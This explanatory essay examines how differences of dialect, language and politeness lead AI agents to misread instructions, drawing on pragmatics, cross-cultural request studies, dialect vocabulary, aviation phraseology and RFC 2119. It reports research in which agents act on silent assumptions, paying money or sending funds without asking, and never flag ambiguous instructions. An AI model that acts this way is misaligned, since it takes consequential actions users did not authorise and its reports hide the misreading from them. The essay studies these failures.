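# How differences of dialect, language and politeness change what AI models take an instruction to mean

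## What is a specification failure, and how can wording cause one without anyone noticing?

People now give computers orders in ordinary language. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and developers train instruction-following models further so that they do what a user asks. An agent is a model with access to tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill. All of these systems work from the user's wording, and people word the same wish differently. A variety is any form of a language that a group of speakers shares, and a dialect is a regional or social variety. Speakers of two varieties of English may share nearly all their grammar and vocabulary and still differ in how they soften an order, number the floors of a building or write a date.

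Differences of dialect, language and politeness can cause a specification failure, in which a system follows a reading of its instructions that the person did not intend. The system may carry out that reading well, without malfunctioning, so the person may not find out until weeks later, or may never find out.

### What the person wants, what the words say, what the system does

The term comes from engineering. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) described specification as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want from it, and distinguished three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes down to represent that goal, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises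 slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does.

In that account, an engineer writes the specification as a mathematical objective. With instruction-following models, users write much of the specification, and they write it in sentences. The three levels still apply, but the meaning of a sentence, unlike the value of a formula, depends partly on where its writer learned the language.

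A misreading of this sort differs from specification gaming, a term Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that learned to circle a harbour collecting points and never finished the race. Nobody would defend that as a reading of "win the race", but a competent colleague from another office might misread an instruction exactly as the system did. Such a misreading is also distinct from malice. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) studies only agents that act without malicious intent, on a misunderstanding of what the user meant or an unjustified assumption about it.

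### How a hearer gets from the words to an order

In linguistics, a directive is an utterance meant to get the hearer to do something, such as an order, a request or a hint. Philosophers of language also separate an utterance's content from its force, which is what the speaker is doing with that content, such as asserting it, asking about it or ordering it. The same content can have different forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction or an order.

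Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, examined sentences whose speakers mean what they say and something more. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wish, but in most settings it is mainly a request. A directive phrased as a question or a statement is an indirect request. In another example, from the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979), "This soup needs salt" can both describe the soup and ask for the salt.

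Many common English ways of making a request mention a condition for making it. Ruytenbeek (2024) explains in *Indirectness* that "Can you shut the door?" asks about the hearer's ability and "I would like you to shut the door" states the speaker's wish. "It's cold in here" gives only a reason for acting, so a hearer who had not noticed the temperature may well take it as a remark about that.

Habit also affects how people understand indirect requests. "Are you able to shut the door?" has the same literal meaning as "Can you shut the door?", but English speakers associate the "can you" form much more strongly with requests. Ruytenbeek reports an older proposal by Bach and Harnish that frequent use shortens the inference, so the hearer recognizes the request without first considering the question about ability. If that is right, understanding an indirect request depends partly on which forms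 a person has heard before, and people who grew up with other forms will have other shortcuts.

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of the longer route, the one a hearer takes without a shortcut. It separates what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, or conveys without saying. In one example, a driver standing by a stopped car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer doesn't mention opening hours or fuel. But people generally treat conversation as cooperative and expect each remark to be relevant to its purpose. This remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell, so the driver takes that as part of the message.

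According to Grice, a hearer works out what a speaker implies from the conventional meaning of the words, the presumption of cooperation, the context and background knowledge. Both people must have access to all of this, and both must know or assume that they do. Grice calls this shared access a "fact (or supposed fact)", and the parenthesis matters because the hearer can draw the inference just as easily when the supposition is false. Grice's own example is a garage round the corner, which in British English can be a place that sells petrol. An American driver might not expect to find petrol there, because in American English a garage is a place to park a car or have one repaired.

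### Ambiguity and underspecification

An ambiguous word or sentence has two or more meanings. "Bat", for example, can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. An underspecified instruction doesn't give enough information, even with its context, to settle on one course of action. The two often occur together, but neither requires the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase has a single, clear meaning, but it doesn't tell the listener which city the speaker will visit. An order to a sports shop for six bats contains an ambiguous word, but it clearly means the equipment.

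She and colleagues call a request to an agent underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine a unique sequence of steps. Whether the same words are sufficient therefore depends on the setting. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request for money. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do. It pays, based on an assumption that the user never stated. A silent assumption is a choice between readings that a model makes without asking or telling the user.

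Researchers define underspecification differently. *LHAW*, a 2026 benchmark of long agent tasks, reserves the term for requests that lack information an agent must obtain to succeed. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid interpretations, each of which could lead to a complete answer. The definition from She and colleagues is better suited to differences between language varieties, because an agent can complete most of the instructions that cause problems there.

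### Three places where varieties diverge

Wording can cause a specification failure by obscuring the force of a request, meaning whether it is an order or a suggestion. Suppose a manager writes to an agent, "You might want to take the pricing page out before this goes to the client." In the offices where this manager has worked, everyone would hear that as an order. An agent that treats it as advice may decide that the client would find the prices useful and send the document with the page still in. The agent understood which page and which client the manager meant, but not that removing the page was required. Linguists have measured how much languages and their varieties differ in how they convey the force of a request.

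The same word can also mean different things in different dialects. An employee in London asks a colleague's agent in Chicago to book "the large meeting room on the first floor" of a building their offices share. In British usage the first floor is the one above the ground floor, but in American usage it normally is the ground floor. If both floors have a large meeting room, the booking goes through even if the agent picks the wrong one. A dictionary would list both senses, but neither person notices the ambiguity because each has only one sense in mind.

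People also leave conventions unstated when everyone around them follows the same ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a customer orders filet mignon without specifying cooked or raw. A diner would be annoyed to get it raw, but a customer at a butcher's shop would not. In an office, the equivalent might be "Schedule the payment for 04/05", which means 5 April to an American reader and 4 May to a British one. A place's conventions for dates, units, currency and so on make up its locale. An order for 50 gallons of cleaning fluid depends on locale too, since the imperial gallon is about a fifth larger than the American one. Some varieties of English also allow a speaker to leave off the plural ending where the context makes the number plain, so "delete the old draft" might cover one file or six.

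In 1983, the linguist Jenny Thomas named part of this pragmatic failure, which happens when a hearer does not grasp what a speaker means by what the speaker says. It comes in two forms. In pragmalinguistic failure, someone gives an expression a force systematically different from the one native speakers normally give it. The manager's "you might want to" would be a case if the recipient came from a place where those words only ever introduce advice.

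Sociopragmatic failure happens when people judge differently how large a favour is, how much authority one person has over another, or how well they know each other. Suppose a new analyst needs a director to correct a figure before noon. In the analyst's last workplace, this would have been a serious imposition on a senior person, so the analyst apologises repeatedly and says there is no hurry. The director, who regards correcting figures as routine, believes there is no hurry. Both people know how each phrase is used in English, but they disagree about what the situation calls for, so learning more phrases would not help.

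Thomas's scheme needs some adjustment here. It takes native speakers as the standard and mainly concerns people who communicate across cultures in a second language. When two people speak different native varieties, an expression may have no single normal force to depart from, and it would be odd to say that either speaker had failed. The scheme also concerns what people do with words, so it helps little with misunderstandings about floors or dates, which come from a word's sense or a missing piece of information.

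### Why nobody notices

People are poor judges of whether others share their meanings. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians. A participant might have to decide whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and then guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. Participants saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so their answers were not random. Two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Yet for most levels of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them. Even those whose answer almost nobody else gave tended to think they were in the majority.

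Judging what a finch resembles is very different from carrying out an order, because two people can disagree about the resemblance and still point to the same bird. The study also did not compare language varieties. Still, its result suggests that people get little internal warning when someone else means something different by a word, so the employee in London has no reason to add "that is, one floor up".

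In conversation, the next reply often exposes a misunderstanding, but an agent's report may hide one. "I have booked the large meeting room on the first floor" repeats the user's own words, so the user will naturally take it as confirmation.

An agent can also finish a task despite a specification failure. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks in full and then with one kind of information ambiguous or missing. When the gap concerned the goal, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask for what they needed. When it concerned the constraints, or conditions the work had to satisfy, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance with those conditions fell by 73.0. When the constraint was missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the constraint checks. Anyone who only counted finished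 tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong when constraints were unclear or missing. The drop in compliance doesn't show that the agents read badly, since nobody can reliably obey a condition they haven't seen. The researchers also created these gaps deliberately, and no dialect was involved.

A good outcome can also hide a misreading. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which agents were given instructions with conflicting demands or ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean either saving or sending a document. No model pointed out the problem to the user. Some happened to choose the less risky interpretation, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". The record of such a run looks the same as if the model had understood the instruction, and the model may choose the riskier interpretation next time. In 2021, Rudner and Toner worried about misspecifications of this general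 type, too subtle to appear in testing and visible only over long periods or at large scale.

### Misreading and lack of ability

A system can also fail because it is not good enough at the job. She and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to "request $30 from Daniel" and finds that it has sent Daniel $30. The instruction doesn't mean that in any variety of English. The agent chose the wrong tool, and the user could hardly have worded the request more clearly.

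The distinction matters for reading the research because many experiments use parallel prompts, versions of one request that differ in dialect, language or politeness but are supposed to ask for the same thing. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in one dialect and gets it wrong in another. In the second case, it may have understood the question and miscalculated, or it may have correctly answered a different question. A score that records only right and wrong answers cannot distinguish these two explanations. Researchers can check fairly simply by spelling out the intended reading in the same dialect and running the task again. If the model then succeeds, the original wording probably caused the error. If it still fails, the cause is more likely something else.

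The check will not sort every case, because a lack of ability can itself cause a specification failure. For example, a model may go to the wrong room because it does not know how the British number their floors. To establish the specification failure, a researcher has to find that what the model did fits another reading of the instruction that some group of speakers would accept.

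## How do languages and varieties of English differ in the way people ask for things?

Since the late 1970s, linguists have compared how people ask for things in different languages, and their work provides much of the evidence on how speakers convey the force of a request. Many of them started from a theory of politeness that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and revised in 1987.

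### Face and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson built their theory on the idea of face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because the speaker is trying to decide what the hearer does next. The speaker can ask bluntly, appeal to friendship, surround the request with apologies and ways out, drop a hint, or give up the idea of asking. Brown and Levinson ranked these options from the least to the most cautious, and proposed that people move up the ranking as a request gets heavier. They put the weight in a formula:

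W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the request is in their culture.

Suppose an employee wants a manager to check a two-page report by tomorrow, and we give illustrative scores from 1 to 5 for social distance, the manager's power and the size of the request. In one office, people feel close after a few weeks, managers rank barely above their staff, and checking a report is an ordinary favour. The scores are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4, and the employee writes, "Have a look at this by tomorrow, would you?" In another office, colleagues stay formal for years, rank matters a lot, and people hesitate to ask for a manager's time. The scores are 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 11, and the employee writes, "I'm a little unsure about the figures in this report, which goes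 out tomorrow." A manager who has moved from the first office to the second would expect a plain request for such a small job, and may read the second message as a comment about the figures rather than a request.

The hearer also sees only the result of the addition. "I was wondering if you could possibly send me the file" might come from a friend asking a large favour or a junior colleague asking a tiny one. Someone who doesn't know the relationship cannot tell which from the wording.

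As Leech and Larina note in *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson claimed universal principles but wrote that the application of those principles "differs systematically across cultures", and within them too. Their formula may still be too simple, because it is a plain sum that gives every term the same weight. Bergman and Kasper (1991) point out in *The Interlanguage of Apologizing* that cultures vary in the weights of such factors as well as in their values. For example, two offices might agree that a manager rates a 4 for power but disagree about how much power should count.

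Other critics have argued that the terms are not independent, since the size of a favour depends partly on who is asking whom. Holtgraves and Yang found signs that when one term is extreme, the others stop mattering, so a person who asks for an enormous favour will be polite even to a close friend.

Role-plays with British and Uruguayan speakers give a rough test of the formula. About fifteen people from each country made each of twelve requests. When asking a friend to get directions from a passer-by, 63% of the Uruguayans used a direct form such as an imperative, compared with 27% of the British. When playing an employee with a record of late repayment who asks a new manager for a loan, every Uruguayan used a conventional phrase like "could you", while nearly half of the British only hinted. In other scenes, such as asking a stranger on a bus to swap seats, the two groups behaved identically.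 Across all twelve scenes, both groups tended to be more direct the closer they were to the hearer, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The size of the imposition barely predicted directness. This counts against the formula, but a test with only twelve scenes could easily miss a real effect.

### The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project

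The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project was the largest early attempt to measure such differences. Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published its main results in 1989. In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, House and Kádár call that year a turning point because the project gave researchers their first systematic way to compare speech acts, such as requests, across languages and varieties. House was one of the project's leaders, so this is not an independent judgment, but later researchers have kept using its categories, including those who dispute its results.

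The project used a questionnaire called a discourse completion test. Each item describes a situation and gives part of a conversation with one line missing, which the participant writes in. In one situation, a student has left a shared kitchen in a mess and a roommate needs it to cook dinner. Others involve borrowing lecture notes or asking for a lift. Because everyone completes the same conversations, researchers can compare the answers across languages.

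They then sorted each answer by how openly its wording showed that it was a request. Belza, in *A questionnaire based comparative study*, a comparison of English and Polish, illustrates the project's nine strategies with a single door:

| Level | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Imperative | Close the door. |
| Direct | Naming the request | I'm asking you to close the door. |
| Direct | Naming it with a softener | I would like to ask you to close the door. |
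| Direct | Stating an obligation | You should close the door. |
| Direct | Stating a wish | I want you to close the door. |
| Conventionally indirect | Making a suggestion | Why don't you close the door? |
| Conventionally indirect | Asking about ability or willingness | Could you close the door, please? |
| Hint | Strong hint | The door is open. |
| Hint | Mild hint | There is a draught in here. |

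The project's labels differ slightly from the philosophers'. Searle classed "I want you to do it" as an indirect request, but the project counted it as direct because it leaves the hearer so little to work out. The percentages therefore depend on how the researchers defined each category.

Conventionally indirect requests were the most common kind in every language the project studied, and hints were the rarest. *Request strategies across languages* (2013), a teaching resource, reports that the conventional forms made up more than half of requests in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish and a much larger share in Australian English. In their 1989 analysis, Blum-Kulka and House ranked Argentinian Spanish as the most direct, followed by Hebrew, with Canadian French and German in the middle and Australian English the least direct. *Australian English Requests*, from CARLA, a language research centre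 at the University of Minnesota, reports that conventionally indirect requests and hints together made up 90% of requests in Australian English.

Most of the Australian requests used a few stock openings, such as "could you" and "would you mind". If speakers use "could you" for nearly everything, hearers can infer little from it about whether they have a choice. They may be able to infer more from the same form in other languages. Karpava (2025), in *The Effect of L1 Linguistic and Cultural Background on L2 Pragmatic Competence*, describes speakers of Cypriot Greek as tending to be direct with close equals and conventionally indirect with strangers or people of higher rank. English speakers use the indirect forms almost everywhere except for small requests between intimates. A Cypriot Greek speaker who hears "Could you pass me that?" from a close friend may therefore reasonably wonder why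 the friend is being so formal.

Speakers of some languages regularly use imperatives where English speakers would ask a question. Ogiermann's *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (2009) explains that direct requests are more central in Polish and Russian than in English and German, where conventionally indirect requests are the most frequent. House and Kádár compare the English "Can you open the window?" with a Chinese request that translates word for word as "Help me open the window." The literal translation would sound like an order to many English speakers, though the original may not have been one.

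In Polish, tone of voice can show that a sentence is a request rather than an order. Belza's example is *Zamknij okno*, "Close the window." Said flatly, it could be either, but with a soft tone and a drawn-out *a* in the first word it is plainly a request. Ordinary spelling shows neither the tone nor the long vowel, so a reader of a typed message has to judge without them which is meant.

### Indirect does not always mean polite

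Brown and Levinson ranked hints as more polite than questions such as "could you", because a hint leaves the hearer freer to ignore it. Blum-Kulka tested this in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987) by asking Hebrew and English speakers to rate requests for both indirectness and politeness. Both groups rated hints as the most indirect, but they rated conventionally indirect requests, such as "could you", as the most polite. Blum-Kulka argues that politeness depends partly on clarity. A hint imposes on the hearer, who has to work out what the speaker wants, while "could you" is easy to understand and still appears to offer a choice.

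Brown and Levinson replied that this effect might occur only in societies that place a high value on a superior's time. The ratings cover only two languages, so they cannot rule that out. They do show that a request can be more indirect without being more polite, so a writer who tries to be more courteous by being vaguer may only make the request less clear.

### Doubts about the questionnaires

People who fill in a questionnaire report what they think they would say. They have plenty of time, nobody replies, and they have a blank line to fill with a request even in situations where they would have said nothing. The project's sample was also mostly Western. Indiana University's teaching pages list the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel as the countries it covered, and the Argentinian data widen that range only a little.

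Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, tested the same kind of fill-in questionnaire on Japanese and American speakers. The Japanese speakers were more direct than the Americans, although linguists often describe Japanese conversation as vague and centred on the hearer, which would suggest more hinting. On a multiple-choice version that offered hinting and saying nothing as options, both groups chose more often to make no request, and the Japanese speakers also hinted more often than before.

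Rose concluded that researchers should not rely on elicited answers, particularly outside the West. The results support the concern that the form of a question changes the answer. They don't establish how Japanese speakers behave in real conversations, because multiple-choice questionnaires are no more natural than fill-in ones, and the common belief about Japanese vagueness may be exaggerated. Karpava found a milder form of the problem when 80 Cypriot Greek students made requests in English. None of them opted out on the fill-in questionnaire, but some did in the multiple-choice and role-play tasks. Otherwise the choice of task made little overall difference, and conventionally indirect requests were the most common in all three.

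Requests in real correspondence can differ from those in questionnaires. Hofweber studied requests in business e-mails by people who use English as a common language at work. Most were direct, which suggested that the writers cared most about getting the job done, and senior staff were more direct than junior staff. The writers' gender and linguistic background changed that pattern. The e-mails differ from the project's questionnaires in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they are much closer to the instructions people give an office agent.

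In Brown and Levinson's account, speakers choose a polite form to reduce a threat. The linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that much of Japanese politeness doesn't work this way. A Japanese speaker who remarks that today is Saturday must use either a plain or a polite form of the verb, depending on who is listening, even though the remark requests nothing and poses no threat. Ide called this *wakimae*, or discernment, meaning that speakers recognise their place in a situation and use the form that fits it. Korean verb endings also mark the speaker's relationship with the listener.

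Speakers of languages with polite verb endings can still choose to hint, give reasons or use a respectful form ironically. But a polite ending on an instruction may show only that the writer is addressing a customer or a superior, and the instruction can still be an order. Translating the ending as "if you would be so kind" adds a softener that the writer never chose, which is one reason tests of language models in Korean or Persian need care.

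### "Please" and other differences within English

*Separated by a common im/politeness marker*, a 2025 follow-up to Murphy and De Felice (2019), reports that several studies, including the 2019 one, have found that British speakers use "please" in directives about twice as often as Americans. Murphy and De Felice took 675 requests from each of two collections of workplace e-mails, one British and one American. They marked up every request by hand or by rule, whatever its wording, so that they could also see where writers left "please" out. The word was mainly a conventional courtesy in the British e-mails, while in the American ones it tended to signal that the writer and the reader were not equals.

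"Please send me the figures by noon" could therefore sound routine to a British reader and a little pointed to an American. Without the "please", the British reader might find it curt, while the American might not notice the omission.

*Separated by a common im/politeness marker* examined a large collection of web pages and found similar numbers of "please" on British and American sites, but with different uses. The British "please" was more routine, whereas the American one seemed to be used more where a request put more at stake between the two people. "Please" may also be rare in conversation. Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2024), in *The magic word*, found it in only 7% of everyday attempts to request something. A reader who relies on "please" to identify requests will therefore miss most of them, and will often be wrong to take it as a sign that a request is optional.

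British and Australian speakers differ in the wording they put around a request. Merrison and colleagues (2012) compared e-mails that British and Australian university students sent to staff. The British students tended to present themselves as dependent on the staff member's help, while the Australians tended to write more as equals. A reader used to one style could misjudge the urgency or size of a request written in the other, even if both requests used "could you". Words such as "quite" can also mislead readers across varieties.

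### When a softened request fails

Cockpit recordings offer some of the best evidence of the risks of softening a request. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Joseph Goguen and the linguist Charlotte Linde analysed transcripts from eight aviation accidents for NASA. They rated how much crew members softened what they said, which linguists call mitigation. Subordinates softened their speech more than captains did, and crews softened theirs less once they recognised an emergency. Goguen and Linde also studied proposals that become orders only if the captain accepts them, which they called draft orders. The draft orders that captains did not take up were more mitigated than the ones they did, and new topics were less likely to be taken up when the speaker mitigated them more.

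These are correlations and may have another explanation. A first officer who doubts a proposal will probably soften it, and a captain may turn it down because it is a poor idea. All eight flights ended in accidents, so the transcripts cannot show how often crews understand softened proposals on ordinary flights.

The crash of Avianca Flight 52 shows the problem. On 25 January 1990, controllers kept the plane from Colombia circling for more than an hour because of bad weather and heavy traffic around New York. The first officer told controllers that the plane needed "priority" and could wait only about five more minutes. After the crew had to abandon their first landing attempt, the captain told the first officer in Spanish to say that they were in an emergency. The first officer acknowledged the controller's next heading and added, "We're running out of fuel." Soon afterwards, a controller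 described a long loop back to the runway and asked whether that was fine with the plane and its fuel. The first officer answered, "I guess so, thank you very much." The engines ran out of fuel, and the plane crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

On the project's scale, "We're running out of fuel" is a hint, because it gives the reason for a request but not the request itself. It also came after a routine acknowledgement, where a pilot might make a passing comment. Testimony to the investigators suggested that some Avianca pilots thought "priority" would get much the same response as "emergency", but the controllers did not treat the two words as equivalent. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate an emergency before the fuel ran out. It listed poor air traffic management and the lack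 of standard, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing factors. Better wording might have saved the plane, but several other things had also gone wrong by then.

### Giving words a fixed force

Aviation authorities have tried to reduce such misunderstandings by agreeing on what certain phrases mean. Under current international rules, "minimum fuel" tells controllers that any further delay may cause the plane to land with less than its planned reserve, but it does not declare an emergency. A pilot who calculates that the plane will land with less than that reserve must call "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel." The meaning of these phrases does not depend on how polite the pilot is or how much authority the controller seems to have.

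Aviation English restricts how some words are used. In 1977, a Dutch co-pilot at Tenerife radioed, "We are now at take-off," while his plane was already moving down the runway. The controller took this to mean that the plane was waiting in position, and the plane hit another aircraft in fog, killing 583 people. Standard phraseology now reserves "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off, and pilots and controllers otherwise say "departure".

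Pilots also read back the important parts of a clearance, such as an altitude or a runway, and the controller listens for mistakes. This catches a misheard number quickly, but it is much less likely to catch a phrase that each side understands differently, because the pilot can repeat the words perfectly. The agent that confirmed a booking "on the first floor" had in effect given a correct read-back. The procedure works well in aviation because pilots and controllers have already agreed on most of the vocabulary.

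Engineers who write internet standards faced a similar problem. "You should close the door" counts as a direct request on the project's scale, but in a technical document "should" could introduce either a requirement or advice. In 1997, Scott Bradner defined such words in a short document called RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore an instruction in particular circumstances, but the reader has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional. Writers who adopt these definitions say so near the start of their document, and Bradner advised them to use the words sparingly.

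The definitions specify exactly how much freedom the reader has, which is unclear in "You might want to take the pricing page out." They don't clarify which pricing page is meant, and they help only readers who know that the writer is using them. Even specialists were sometimes unsure whether an ordinary lower-case "should" had its defined meaning, until a further document, RFC 8174, limited the special meanings to words in capitals in 2017.

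## How can the same words give two readers different instructions?

Engineers can give SHOULD one meaning because their readers all use the same short list of definitions. Office messages have no such list, and people rarely look up a word they have used all their lives.

### Words that point to different actions

Suppose a committee secretary is told, "Please table the budget proposal on Thursday." In Britain the secretary will put the proposal on Thursday's agenda, and in the United States the secretary will take it off. According to Grammarphobia's *Table talk* (2026), which draws on the Oxford English Dictionary, the British sense dates from at least 1653 and goes back to the table in the House of Commons where clerks receive motions. The American sense, to postpone something and often to shelve it for good, first appears in 1849. "On the table" means "under discussion" in both countries,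 even though the American verb means to put off discussion.

Slaw's *Let's Table That*, a note for Canadian lawyers, mentions that Winston Churchill noticed the two meanings of "table" during the Second World War. In Churchill's account, British staff officers wanted to table an urgent paper, meaning to bring it up for discussion, but the Americans thought they wanted to put it away. The two sides argued for some time before realising that they agreed.

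"Revert" is riskier for an agent, because an agent with access to a file can carry out either meaning. To revert a document usually means to restore an earlier version. The Oxford Learner's Dictionaries also give the sense "to reply", marked as especially Indian and rather formal, with the example "kindly revert with your updated CV". A manager in Mumbai who writes "Please revert on the draft contract by Friday" wants an answer, but a reader who knows only the first sense might undo a week of edits. The grammar is a clue, since the Indian verb takes no object and people revert *on* a draft, but a hurried reader could assume the "on" was a mistake.

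Indian English also has "prepone", which means to move something to an earlier time. Merriam-Webster describes it as a word used in official and professional writing, and gives examples about a court hearing and a film's release. A reader who doesn't know "prepone" will notice that and can look it up, but a reader who knows only one meaning of "table" or "revert" may not realize that the writer meant another.

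"Prepone" is also clearer than the phrases many other English speakers use instead. "Prepone Wednesday's meeting by two days" can only mean moving it to Monday. Feist and Duffy (2015), in *Moving beyond 'Next Wednesday'*, discuss a sentence McGlone and Harding devised in 1998, in which a Wednesday meeting has been "moved forward two days". Some people take the new day to be Monday and others Friday. Those who had just read sentences in which people move through time, such as "we passed the deadline", more often answered Friday, while those who had read sentences in which events move, such as "the deadline passed", more often answered Monday. Merriam-Webster's *The Ambiguity of Pushing 'Up' and 'Back'* finds the same ambiguity in "move it up an hour" and "push it back a week".

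In general English, "just now" means either at this moment or a moment ago, according to Dictionary.com. In South Africa it can also refer to the future. A contributor to a linguists' mailing list, signing as Lynne, traces that sense to 1900 and the influence of Afrikaans *netnou*. Lynne adds that "now-now" is sooner than "just now" but not quite "now". The Dictionary of South African English quotes a 1990 school magazine that jokingly defined "now" as soon, "now now" as in a few minutes and "just now" as later. If a supplier in Johannesburg writes "I'm sending you our new bank details just now", a reader elsewhere may assume the details have already arrived, search the inbox for them and pay into the old account.

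A reader can translate every word of a clock time correctly and still get the time wrong. "Half seven" is colloquial British English for half past seven, but the German *halb sieben*, literally "half seven", means half past six (Marian, *'Half five', 'half seven', 'half ten'*). English relates the half hour to the hour before, while German relates it to the next one (Walter, 2018, *What time is it?*). If a British visitor asks a German assistant to book a taxi for "half seven", the taxi could come an hour early.

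A reader can mistake the day for the month in a numeric date, such as the payment due on 04/05, only when both numbers are 12 or less and they differ. This is true of 132 dates a year, a little over a third. An American who reads 25/12 knows that there is no twenty-fifth month. W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)* gives the example of 02/04/03, which could mean 2 April 2003, 4 February 2003 or, if the year comes first, 3 April 2002. It recommends writing the year in full and putting it first, as in 2002-04-03, which is the standard set by ISO, the international standards body.

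### A country label is only a rough guide

People in Britain can take the same words to mean different things. YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'* cites a 2017 survey in which a third of northerners would arrive in the middle of the day if someone from the south of England invited them to "dinner". The later survey found that Britons making weekend plans could also miss each other by a week, and that age mattered more than region. Marti and colleagues estimated that even common nouns each have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of their meaning in the population. Their American participants overestimated how many people shared their judgments.

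In January 2019, YouGov also asked Britons and Americans what several polite phrases mean. For "I hear what you say", 58% of Americans chose "I accept your point of view", and 32% thought the speaker disagreed and wanted to end the discussion. Among Britons, 45% chose the first meaning and 48% the second. If an agent proposed cancelling a software subscription and the manager replied, "I hear what you say", most of the Americans surveyed would have taken that as agreement. An agent that had learned that the British mean the opposite would do little better with a British manager, because the British respondents were almost evenly divided.

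YouGov ran the survey for fun, taking the phrases and their supposed translations from an internet joke about British understatement. People had to choose from the readings listed, and some probably recognised the joke. A controlled experiment on single words gives better evidence, though from far fewer people.

### "Quite" and "very" in Britain and America

*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) examines five words that adjust the strength of an adjective: "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". Usage guides have long held that "quite" strengthens an adjective in American English and often weakens it in British English. The researchers asked whether such differences come from the words' literal meanings or from people's ideas about why a speaker chose them. For example, if the British expect more politeness, they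 might discount a softening word as good manners, even though its literal meaning is the same for them as for Americans.

In the first experiment, 23 people in the UK and 26 in the US read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks a friend for tips on baking bread and says, "You've been very helpful." Participants then moved a slider, from minimally to maximally, to show how helpful Amy had found the tips. Each person rated all five words with seven adjectives, such as "helpful", "boring" and "difficult", and also rated the adjectives alone. The researchers put everyone's answers on a common scale, to allow for people who use only the middle of a slider. They then measured each word's effect by subtracting the rating for the adjective alone from the rating with the word.

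Both groups ranked the five words in the same order, from "slightly" up to "extremely", but two words differed in strength between the countries. "Quite" was 0.28 standard deviations weaker for the British, and "very" was stronger for them by the same amount. In this experiment, the difference in "quite" appeared only with negative adjectives, in phrases like "quite difficult", though most people would illustrate it with faint praise such as "quite good".

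A test of all five words together gave solid evidence that the countries differed (p = 0.006). The evidence for individual words was weaker, at p = 0.023 for "quite" and p = 0.032 for "very". A strict correction for testing five words would require p below 0.01, which neither word meets.

The second experiment, with 39 new participants, replaced the speaker with a narrator who stated that the tips were very helpful, so there was no need to protect anyone's feelings. If politeness alone explained the national differences, they should have disappeared. The difference in "very" did, but the difference in "quite" remained. This suggests that the literal meaning of "quite" differs between the countries, although readers may still assume that a narrator chooses words for a reason.

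In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark from the first experiment was. The ratings helped to predict how strongly people had interpreted the remarks, so politeness does affect interpretation. The British and American ratings differed somewhat, but those differences did not help to explain why the two groups had read the words differently (p = 0.60). This rules out the simplest politeness explanation, that a gap in perceived politeness produces a matching gap in meaning. More complicated politeness explanations remain possible, and the researchers built a mathematical model to look for them.

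### A listener who reasons about a speaker

The Rational Speech Act framework is a mathematical version of Grice's account of conversation. It describes a listener who works out what a speaker means by asking why the speaker chose those words and not others. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) extended it to politeness in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. In their running example, Bob reads Ann a poem and asks what she thought. If Ann says it was terrible, Bob can be fairly sure that it was, because she would not say that just to be kind. If she says it was amazing, either the poem is good or Ann is being nice. In their full model, the speaker also wants to be seen as both honest and kind, and therefore prefers vague answers such as "It wasn't terrible."

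Machino and colleagues used a simpler version with three steps. The first is an imaginary literal listener, who knows what the words mean and gives no thought to the speaker:

L0(s | w) ∝ M(w, s) × P(s)

Here w is what the speaker says, such as "very helpful", and s is the true state, such as how helpful the tips were. P(s) is how likely each state seemed before anyone spoke. M(w, s) is the literal meaning, which equals 1 if the words fit the state and a number close to 0 if they don't. Each phrase fits the states between its lower and upper thresholds. L0(s | w) is the probability this listener gives to state s after hearing w, and the sign ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

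The second step is a speaker who wants to be informative, kind and brief. The value of a phrase to this speaker is:

U(w | s) = a × ln L0(s | w) + b × K(w) − C(w)

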